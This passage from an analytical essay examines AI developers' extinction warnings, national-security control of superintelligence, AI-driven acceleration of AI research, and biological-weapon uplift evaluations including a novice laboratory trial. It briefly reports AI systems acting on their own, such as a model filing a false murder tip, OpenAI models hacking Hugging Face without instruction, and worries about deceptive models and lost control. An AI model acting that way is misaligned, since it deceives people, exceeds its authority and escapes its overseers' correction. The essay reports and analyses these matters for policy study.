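According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. So at least one executive expected that frightening officials would hurt business.

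Musk's company xAI doesn't belong on a list of developers that don't talk about catastrophe, though defenders of the warnings sometimes put it there with Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. By 2024 Musk had been warning of human extinction for more than ten years. The company's own publications may not mention catastrophe, but an official who hears Musk warn of extinction still hears it from the head of an AI company. In September 2026, by which time xAI had become SpaceXAI, Musk also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, as did Altman, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

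The others' views had diverged by then. Huang had become firmer. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that in July he called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense". Zuckerberg no longer treated the subject as hysteria, but he rejected a coordinated slowdown and said each company had reason enough to train its models safely. He said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and he advised companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people rather than racing towards AI that improves itself.

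Nadella's position changed the most. In September he responded to Amodei by backing deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. A month later he wrote that companies should assume a model is compromised, contain it from the start, and ensure that an authorised person can always shut it down mid-task. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) links his post to a series of incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a murder case. Nadella was recommending precautions rather than predicting extinction, but this was still far from his position in 2023.

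Critics can reply that these companies sell different things. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains a model, so a slowdown would hurt it. Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Companies like these have large profits to lose from new rules, and they depend less than OpenAI or Anthropic on investors who believe in superintelligence. Fear of AI could therefore hurt Nvidia and help Anthropic. Nvidia can also benefit from fear of lesser dangers. In late September it released software to stop AI agents from exceeding their authority, and one of its vice presidents said the software could have prevented OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

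The reply has some force, and it weakens defenders' earlier prediction that every developer would take up such talk if it sold products. By autumn 2026 more developers had taken it up, but the incidents had happened in the meantime, so executives may simply have had more to worry about. We would expect the same shift whether fear had become better for sales or the evidence had become more alarming.

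The argument from silence is strongest for the White House. In September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and he phoned Huang during a presentation to say so. An executive who wanted to please him that month would have done better to dismiss the danger. Yet Trump did not doubt AI's strategic value. According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he wrote the same month that whoever won AI would win, and he announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force. He named nobody to run it and gave no date. A government can evidently accept that AI is powerful while rejecting the warning that usually comes with that claim.

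### People with less to gain

Many of the people who warn of catastrophe don't sell AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, stayed in academia and became one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was ready to lose shares worth millions of dollars to remain free to criticise the company. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Lina Khan, who policed large companies as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In 2023 she put the chance that AI would kill everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent" and called herself an optimist.

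More employees spoke out in September 2026. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports two cases that month in which former Anthropic safety researchers aired their fears, one of them Jacob Coxon's resignation. Days later, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind until July, then wrote that he sincerely believed AI could kill everyone and that little time might remain to prevent it. According to Newtalk's *Google前研究員也發聲 警告AI恐消滅全人類* (2026), he thought people could still manage AI safely if its developers stopped racing one another. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes a departing Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

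Employees also hear what their managers say when no journalist is present. Around the end of 2023, a journalist asked an employee of a leading developer whether the founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee said they had discussed it in private with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine. An anonymous insider's impression is weak evidence, but this one is based on private conversations, where people feigning concern would be most likely to stop pretending.

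Critics can fairly reply that most of this testimony doesn't confirm what developers say about particular models. Hinton and Bengio support the general claim that advanced AI is dangerous, but not necessarily everything a developer says about its latest model. Former employees have seen more of the models, but those who left in September mostly talked about where the technology is going.

### What 272 experts said

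A large recent study of specialists' beliefs has the same limit. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts came from universities, industry, governments and civil society. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

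Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years.

The experts gave their highest risk estimate to AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, weapons development, cyber offence and a system's ability to spread copies of itself. Their average estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were (confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), and 12% with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The estimates for people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks were almost the same, at 21% and 12%.

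These are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction, and one extremely expensive cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anybody. The numbers are also probably too high. Some participants volunteered through a public form, and they may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues add that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Even if the true figure were several times lower, the belief that AI might soon cause a catastrophe would still be common among people who work on its risks. A chief executive who expresses it is saying something that many people believe without being paid to promote a model.

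The panel's answers do little to promote AI developers and suggest that many specialists fear these companies as well as their models. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from the concentration of power among those who own AI at 18%, and from reckless competition between developers or states at about 17%. It also held developers and governments mainly responsible for addressing most of the risks.

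None of the experts had to examine a particular model to answer. The last round ended about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and an expert could see a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and still think the announcement was nonsense.

### Why they keep building

Another reply to the defence is to ask why people who believe such warnings continue their work. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling". He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

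The dilemma is a serious charge against the companies' conduct but a much weaker test of what they believe, because a company can believe its product is dangerous and still keep building it. The executives who backed the 2023 pause letter and kept building may have meant what it said. One of Newport's readers compares the AI companies to oil companies in the 1970s, which understood the risks of their product and kept selling it.

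Newport's argument shows that if developers believe their warnings, they are knowingly risking other people's lives, and their sincerity is no reason to leave that decision to them.

### Motive and truth

Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument about executives is beside the point. They write that whether a chief executive can raise money by discussing danger "can tell us a little" about how much to trust him, but very little about the danger. The risk may be real whether or not talking about it is profitable, so to learn whether superintelligence would kill people, we have to ask how such a machine would behave and whether anyone could make it friendly.

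They are accusing the critics of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but chemists accept the structure because experiments confirmed it.

Huang, for example, inferred the motive from his belief that the warnings were false. He said in September 2026 that claims about the end of the world made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". The motive therefore can't serve as evidence that the warnings are false. Anyone who rejects the warnings because of a supposed motive would also have to reject Huang's reassurances, since Nvidia sells more chips when AI development doesn't slow down.

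Motive does matter, however, when the speaker is the only witness. Suppose one new model in ten has some dangerous ability, and the developer always announces the ability when a model has it. If the developer also falsely announces it for 5% of the models that lack it, an announcement raises the probability that the ability is real from 10% to about 69%. If the developer has so much to gain from false announcements that it makes them for half of those models, an announcement raises the probability only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A strong motive to exaggerate makes testimony weaker evidence, or at worst no evidence, but it never makes the claim less likely than it was before anybody spoke.

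How much a company's motive matters therefore depends on what other evidence there is. Arguments about superintelligence are public, and readers can judge them without trusting Anthropic or OpenAI, as Yudkowsky and Soares ask them to. Once Britain's AI Security Institute had confirmed that Mythos could take over a test network, Anthropic's reasons for saying so hardly affected whether to believe it. Motive matters a great deal when a company reports tests on an unreleased model that no outsider has seen. The company is then the only source, and a defender who cites the genetic fallacy is asking people to ignore its motive, which is the main thing they know about it.

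The fallacy can also favour the developers, when people assume that a sincere warning must be correct. A founder who has worried about AI since 2009 may be too ready to see the danger he fears in an ambiguous test result.

### Which accusation the defence answers

Of the three accusations critics make, deliberate deception is the weakest. People worried about AI before there was anything to sell, and Kokotajlo was willing to lose a fortune to criticise the company that was supposedly profiting from the fear. Both facts count heavily against the idea that the industry's warnings are a lie, although they are better evidence about researchers than about the people who run the companies.

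Altman is the hardest case. In his 2015 blog posts he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he left this threat out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. If he were using extinction to impress officials, he would surely have mentioned it there. But he might also have tailored his warnings to his audience, leaving extinction out because he thought it would bring unwelcome rules, or he may simply have changed his mind. His early statements make it likely that he was once worried, but they don't rule out that he and other executives opportunistically choose which of their real fears to voice, and when.

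The defence is weakest against the structural argument, which could be right even if every speaker is sincere. If it is right, we should expect sincere believers to head the leading companies, many of them with a long record of worrying about AI. Grace's history and the resignations don't bear on the argument, but Trump's scorn for the warnings is slight evidence against it, since it suggests that officials don't always reward such warnings.

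## Superintelligence and the argument over national-security control

President Trump dismissed the warnings of catastrophe but still wanted to win the AI race. Many people, by contrast, believe superintelligence could be catastrophic but don't want security agencies to take charge of it. Others who fear it just as much think only those agencies could handle it. An official who accepts a developer's warning therefore still has to decide whether AI mainly threatens her own country, in which case her country should master it first, or threatens everyone, in which case rivals should restrain it together.

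### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for government control in "Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. He thought AI able to do complex office and research work at least as well as humans could arrive by 2027, and that superintelligence would follow about a year later. According to Lawfare, he claimed that reaching superintelligence first would give the United States or China "a decisive economic and military advantage".

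The argument starts with AI that can do AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

A small lead could then become a large one. Suppose one country automates its AI research six months before another, and its progress speeds up tenfold. By the time the second country automates its own, the first will have made progress that would previously have taken five years.

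Finally, the leader would have to turn better AI into military power. Superintelligence would mainly be a way to invent weapons faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example by using a cyberweapon to wreck a country's infrastructure all at once. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome nuclear deterrence, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by shooting down any missiles fired in reply.

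Aschenbrenner concluded that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence would be America's "most important national defense project". He also thought poor security at AI laboratories would let the Chinese Communist Party obtain the key breakthroughs within one to two years.

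He also argued for racing on safety grounds, because a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making its system safe without losing its lead, while a country one or two months ahead could not. This argument depends on his belief that researchers could work out how to control superintelligence in roughly that time. A two-year lead would do little to reassure someone who thinks it would take decades.

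Aschenbrenner stood to gain if people believed him. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his account for seeking outside comments on a safety document, and The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside the essays. The fund is poor evidence that he doubted his own forecast, since anyone who sincerely expected an AI boom would want to invest in it. His record is a better test, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his dated predictions, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He had expected governments to tighten security, but they made commercial deals and loosened export controls.

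### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept most of Aschenbrenner's premises but reject his government project. They too have interests, including Wang's defence contract and Hendrycks's position as director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that exists to reduce these risks. Their advice to adopt AI weapons and expand the means of cyber-sabotage would benefit defence contractors, though those contractors would lose what might be their largest contract if the government also followed the advice against a crash programme to build superintelligence.

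"Superintelligence Strategy" objects that rivals would try to stop such a project. China might be destroyed along with everyone else if the United States built superintelligence and lost control of it, and would be at America's mercy if the United States kept control. Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the project in either case, and American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already exists.

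A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could climb a ladder of increasingly hostile acts:

- Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
- Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training of the model. Training is unpredictable anyway, so the victim may put a disappointing result down to bad luck.
- Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
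- Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
- The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A targeted AI project would be hard to protect. The paper estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a voluntary moratorium that would begin when tests revealed a dangerous ability such as hacking. It argues that "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities" and that, without inspections, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a form of the critics' argument that warnings advertise AI's strategic value, but the paper treats the danger as real.

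MAIM would put intelligence agencies at the centre of AI policy, though mainly to hold other states back. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for rivals to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and eventually accept inspections and shared off-switches. It warns that officials who fear losing a race would tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

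*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats threatened sabotage as one of several possible futures and says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and reliably disrupt it. The paper's precedents include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but they are weaker evidence that two equals would deter each other, because neither Germany nor Iran could do the same to its attackers. Sabotage also works best when nobody knows about it, which makes it hard to use as a deterrent.

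*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down. But if developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A government that improved its laboratories' security, as Aschenbrenner wanted, could therefore make war more likely.

### A threat to one nation or to humanity

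Gideon Futerman, who writes as a member of the AI safety community, shares Aschenbrenner's fear of superintelligence but thinks Aschenbrenner's essays made the danger worse. He says the essays described a race with China as inevitable when it was a political choice, which made it easier to persuade officials to run one.

Futerman's criticism rests on a distinction within securitization theory. In ordinary securitization, the thing in danger is usually a state. Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritization when it is something larger, such as the West, world socialism or humanity. The difference affects which emergency measures seem reasonable. People defending a nation seek secrecy, military strength and a lead over the enemy, while those defending humanity are more likely to consider mutual restraint, inspections and limits on what any state may build.

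Futerman counted 31 mentions of national security in "Situational Awareness" and six of humanity. The word "existential" appears seven times, three times about a race with China and only once clearly about AI's threat to human survival. Counting words is a crude method, but Aschenbrenner also focused on a foreign threat when he described the scenario that most kept him awake, in which China or another adversary steals an automated AI researcher.

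The historical evidence comes from Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto on why great powers fail to deal with threats to everyone. Sears examined ten attempts to present something as a danger to humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming and AI. He found that when these attempts failed, the great powers had not agreed on the common danger, and arguments about national survival had prevailed.

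The closest parallel to controlling superintelligence is controlling atomic energy. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international body. The plan collapsed because the Soviet Union would not forgo the bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Scientists who had wanted international control lost their influence as the security establishment took over. Futerman draws some hope from this, because neither side has superintelligence yet, so neither would have to give it up first.

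He counts biological weapons, nuclear proliferation, nuclear winter and the ozone hole as at least partial successes. The ozone hole is a weak comparison for AI because no military wanted the refrigerant gases that caused it. Biological weapons are a better comparison because some states wanted them. But the treaty banning them had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

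Sears's cases also leave cause and effect uncertain. National arguments may have prevented cooperation, or governments that already distrusted each other may have found national arguments more convincing. If distrust came first, changing the language AI safety advocates use might have little effect. Futerman had written that a national framing was dangerous by definition. When a reader objected, he conceded that this was badly put, since Sears's definition of failure already includes failing to deal with the threat.

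Futerman also argues, without relying on history, that if superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, a nuclear power that saw a rival approaching it would be tempted to attack first. In his view, an American race for dominance therefore invites war if Chinese leaders understand what is at stake, and if they don't, the United States has no rival to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using threats to manage this temptation to attack, while Futerman thinks it gives both sides a reason to negotiate a halt. He adds that much useful work, such as setting technical standards and testing models, doesn't require an emergency.

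The reader who had objected to Futerman's wording also thought political opposition to sensible action was too strong to overcome without more outreach to national-security officials. Futerman replied that a dangerous alternative does not become good because cooperation is unlikely. He is right, but he doesn't show that a halt is achievable.

Anthropic has argued for both a US-led advantage and international coordination. When it announced Mythos in April 2026, it wanted the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for the option of a slowdown that developers in several countries would join under the same conditions. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. It also acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms-control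 systems took decades to build. Hidden training runs are also a problem for deterrence by sabotage, because a state has to find a project before it can threaten it.

### How much AI research AI already does

The claim that AI will automate AI research has much better support now than when Aschenbrenner wrote. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos as without any AI, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat high.

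Claude was best at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

A more open-ended test compared researchers with Claude agents on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. A group of agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

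Deciding what to investigate was harder for the models. Anthropic selected 129 moments because the researcher had gone down a wrong path, then asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged Mythos's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

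All these figures come from a company that sells the model. METR, an outside non-profit that tests frontier models, has since spent months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the study's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

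Cotra then works out how much faster the researchers must have become. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. For better algorithms alone to double the overall pace, they must improve about two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying labour by four only doubles the rate of discovery, so labour would have to rise four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

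According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclosed where they relied on the redacted material. It also wrote that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

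One dispute is about how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says METR attributed 80% of it to AI. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this, he estimates AI's share at less than half. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45, so ten times the labour with no extra computing power would yield only about 3.5 times the progress.

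OpenAI's data also provide evidence that AI progress has recently accelerated at the company. OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, before the final stages of training, predicted text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This trend alone doesn't show whether AI researchers or more chips caused the acceleration.

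AI already does much of the engineering in AI research and has made the whole process considerably faster, but nobody has shown that it can choose the direction of research without people. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing regular figures on how much of the research AI performs, and the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor them.

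### Whether a lead would grow

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that in many models, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on one number, *r*. Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even with a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI researchers' ability to find them, and the acceleration fades.

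Estimating *r* is difficult because some algorithms help only with very large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If a company credits the technique with the whole fourfold gain, it is partly measuring the effect of the extra chips, which wouldn't be available in a sudden takeoff. Davidson thinks the error is probably small, given how companies are likely to do the calculation, but he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

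Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders usually estimated. Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks* likewise finds that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. If algorithms matter this much, automated researchers could extend a lead without waiting for new data centres, which supports the argument. But a rival can copy or steal an algorithm much more easily than a data centre, which weakens it.

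The same figures cast some doubt on *Superintelligence Strategy*, which called computing power the dominant factor in AI performance and proposed tracking advanced chips the way states track enriched uranium. A state that judged a rival's progress by the size of its data centres could be badly wrong, and the threat of sabotage depends on judging that progress correctly. Tracking chips is still useful, since Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

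Even an *r* well above 1 wouldn't guarantee that one country pulled away from the rest. Rivals might automate their own research soon afterwards, or steal the leader's model. The leader would also meet bottlenecks, as Anthropic did with human review as soon as Claude was writing most of its code. In its April announcement, Anthropic said it expected abilities like those of Mythos to spread soon.

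The programmer Jeremy Howard thinks Anthropic is widening its own lead by using its strongest model for AI research. In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that a company which believes in slowing down should stop using that model itself and let everyone else use it. Howard himself wants as many people as possible to have access to self-improving AI, not a slowdown, because he fears the imbalance of power more.

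### Turning a lead into dominance

There is no comparable evidence that superintelligence would give one state military dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes perfect missile shields and "transparent" oceans in which submarines can't hide, but these are conjectures because nobody has built a superintelligent system. The cyberweapon it describes is less speculative, since AI can already find software flaws. But that ability doesn't show that a state could disable an enemy's nuclear forces, and an attacker would have to disable nearly all of them at once.

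Turning better research into hardware would also take time. Anthropic expects some things to stay slow even if AI research is fully automated, because more intelligence can't reveal in a weekend what a drug does over decades, or immediately change how factories work. The same surely applies to a network of submarine detectors, which somebody has to manufacture, place in the ocean and test. A rival might use those years to hide its forces better or to attack. Software weapons would face fewer of these delays.

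The leader must also be able to control what it has built. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state that let AI improve itself at full speed would probably lose control of it under present safeguards. Aschenbrenner was more confident of keeping control, though *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* judges that later research on deceptive behaviour by AI models has weakened his case. Kaplan, whose company is closer to automated research than most, says developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

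Governments may still act as if the whole argument were sound. A five per cent chance that a rival will gain permanent dominance would alarm any defence ministry, which can't wait for proof. So officials take the forecast seriously, but they have to weigh that chance against the chance of provoking a war or losing control.

### Leicht's change of mind

In 2025, Leicht argued that a security takeover was far from certain and that predicting one might help cause it. In his 2026 essay, *Locked Down*, he expects one ("This will happen") and calls his new attitude "optimistic fatalism".

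He changed his mind partly because an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and because officials had begun to decide who could use the most capable models. He also expects dangerous abilities to reach models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. When officials ask whether someone will steal a model or get round its restrictions, developers can offer only probabilities, which won't satisfy an intelligence agency.

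Leicht thinks governments can control AI more easily than they controlled earlier inventions. The printing press spread because no state was strong enough to stop it, and encryption escaped control because it was only software. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, expensive chips and the government's goodwill. A state that controlled the chips and the best models could also use those models to monitor everyone else's and stay ahead. His prediction of lasting control is a version of the compounding-lead argument in which the state keeps its lead through surveillance as well as research.

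Leicht expects the takeover to come in small steps. Developers already comply with informal requests because they fear something worse. Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency would see new models early, and its officials would discover that they could delay a release by taking longer over their tests. He declines to describe the most extreme outcomes because he thinks writing about them could help bring them about.

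Advertising by developers plays little part in Leicht's account, which puts more weight on frightened officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became involved after small banks worried about cyberattacks. Leicht argues that the developers' own fear makes them less likely to resist government control. He writes that Anthropic takes security unusually seriously, and that companies that think they are approaching superintelligence may be relieved to hand some of the responsibility to the government.

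Leicht does not welcome national-security control of AI, and he would accept more misuse of AI in return for wider access. But he thinks the security case is too strong to defeat, so he wants to divide the power it creates. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to become better at testing models than the intelligence agencies are. He warns that once the important facts are classified, the intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to decide.

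Leicht's forecast is better supported than Aschenbrenner's political predictions were, because some of the measures already exist. But it is hard to disprove, because he says officials will often overreach and then partly retreat. He can therefore count a new restriction as progress towards the takeover and its partial repeal as a normal pause. A clearer test would be whether civilian agencies and outside evaluators still have access to the most capable models after the next serious incident.

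## Evidence on help with biological weapons

Researchers can test some of developers' claims about biological weapons, whereas nobody can yet test whether superintelligence would give one state lasting dominance. They can question a model, ask specialists to judge its advice, or let people use it in a laboratory and see how far they get. Each method covers a different part of what an attacker would have to do.

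### From a test score to a weapon

To use a biological weapon, a person would need the relevant knowledge, the manual skill to carry out laboratory procedures, and the right materials and equipment. They would then have to produce the agent in a dangerous form and quantity, and release it. Failing at any one of these five stages would normally stop the attack.

Help at one stage can therefore matter less than it seems. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of passing each of five stages, given success at the earlier ones. The chance of completing all five is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,100. A model that made success at the knowledge stage certain and changed nothing else would raise this to 1 in 625. Raising the chance at every stage from 20% to 28% would help slightly more, bringing it to about 1 in 580.

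Developers mostly test knowledge and planning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September, includes these results:

| Test | Stage it comes closest to | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test: multiple-choice questions with images | Knowledge | 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts |
| Two long virology tasks about obtaining a pathogen | Knowledge and acquisition, on paper | 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
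| Designing DNA that gets past manufacturers' safety screening | Acquisition, on paper | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens; Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all 10 |
| Specialists plan an attack with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | All stages, on paper | Median of 2 from the biologists; nobody gave a 4 |

The score on virology questions measures the stage furthest from a finished weapon, although it looks the most alarming. A model can answer a specialist's question correctly and still be of little use to someone who wouldn't know to ask it. Novices may also fail to notice when the model is wrong. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their later work.

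Small differences between scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Mythos 5 went from scoring below Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to scoring above it. The company plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.

Specialists can judge a whole plan, but Anthropic relied on very few of them. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a score of zero. Their ratings also reflect how much the model helps an expert, which may be quite different from how much it helps a beginner. None of the tests in the table required anyone to make anything.

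### A trial in a real laboratory

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. On whether someone could synthesise a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu, he said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", according to a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki. A month later, researchers began giving the same model to novices in a laboratory.

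The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was the largest of its kind when published. Most studies from 2023 and 2024 had asked people to plan procedures or look up information, and the few laboratory studies were small or short.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Half were in biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

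Participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. Together they imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the study was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no protocol, and participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

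The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

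The other results lean towards a small benefit. None of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference, but the AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest case was growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had reached the step.

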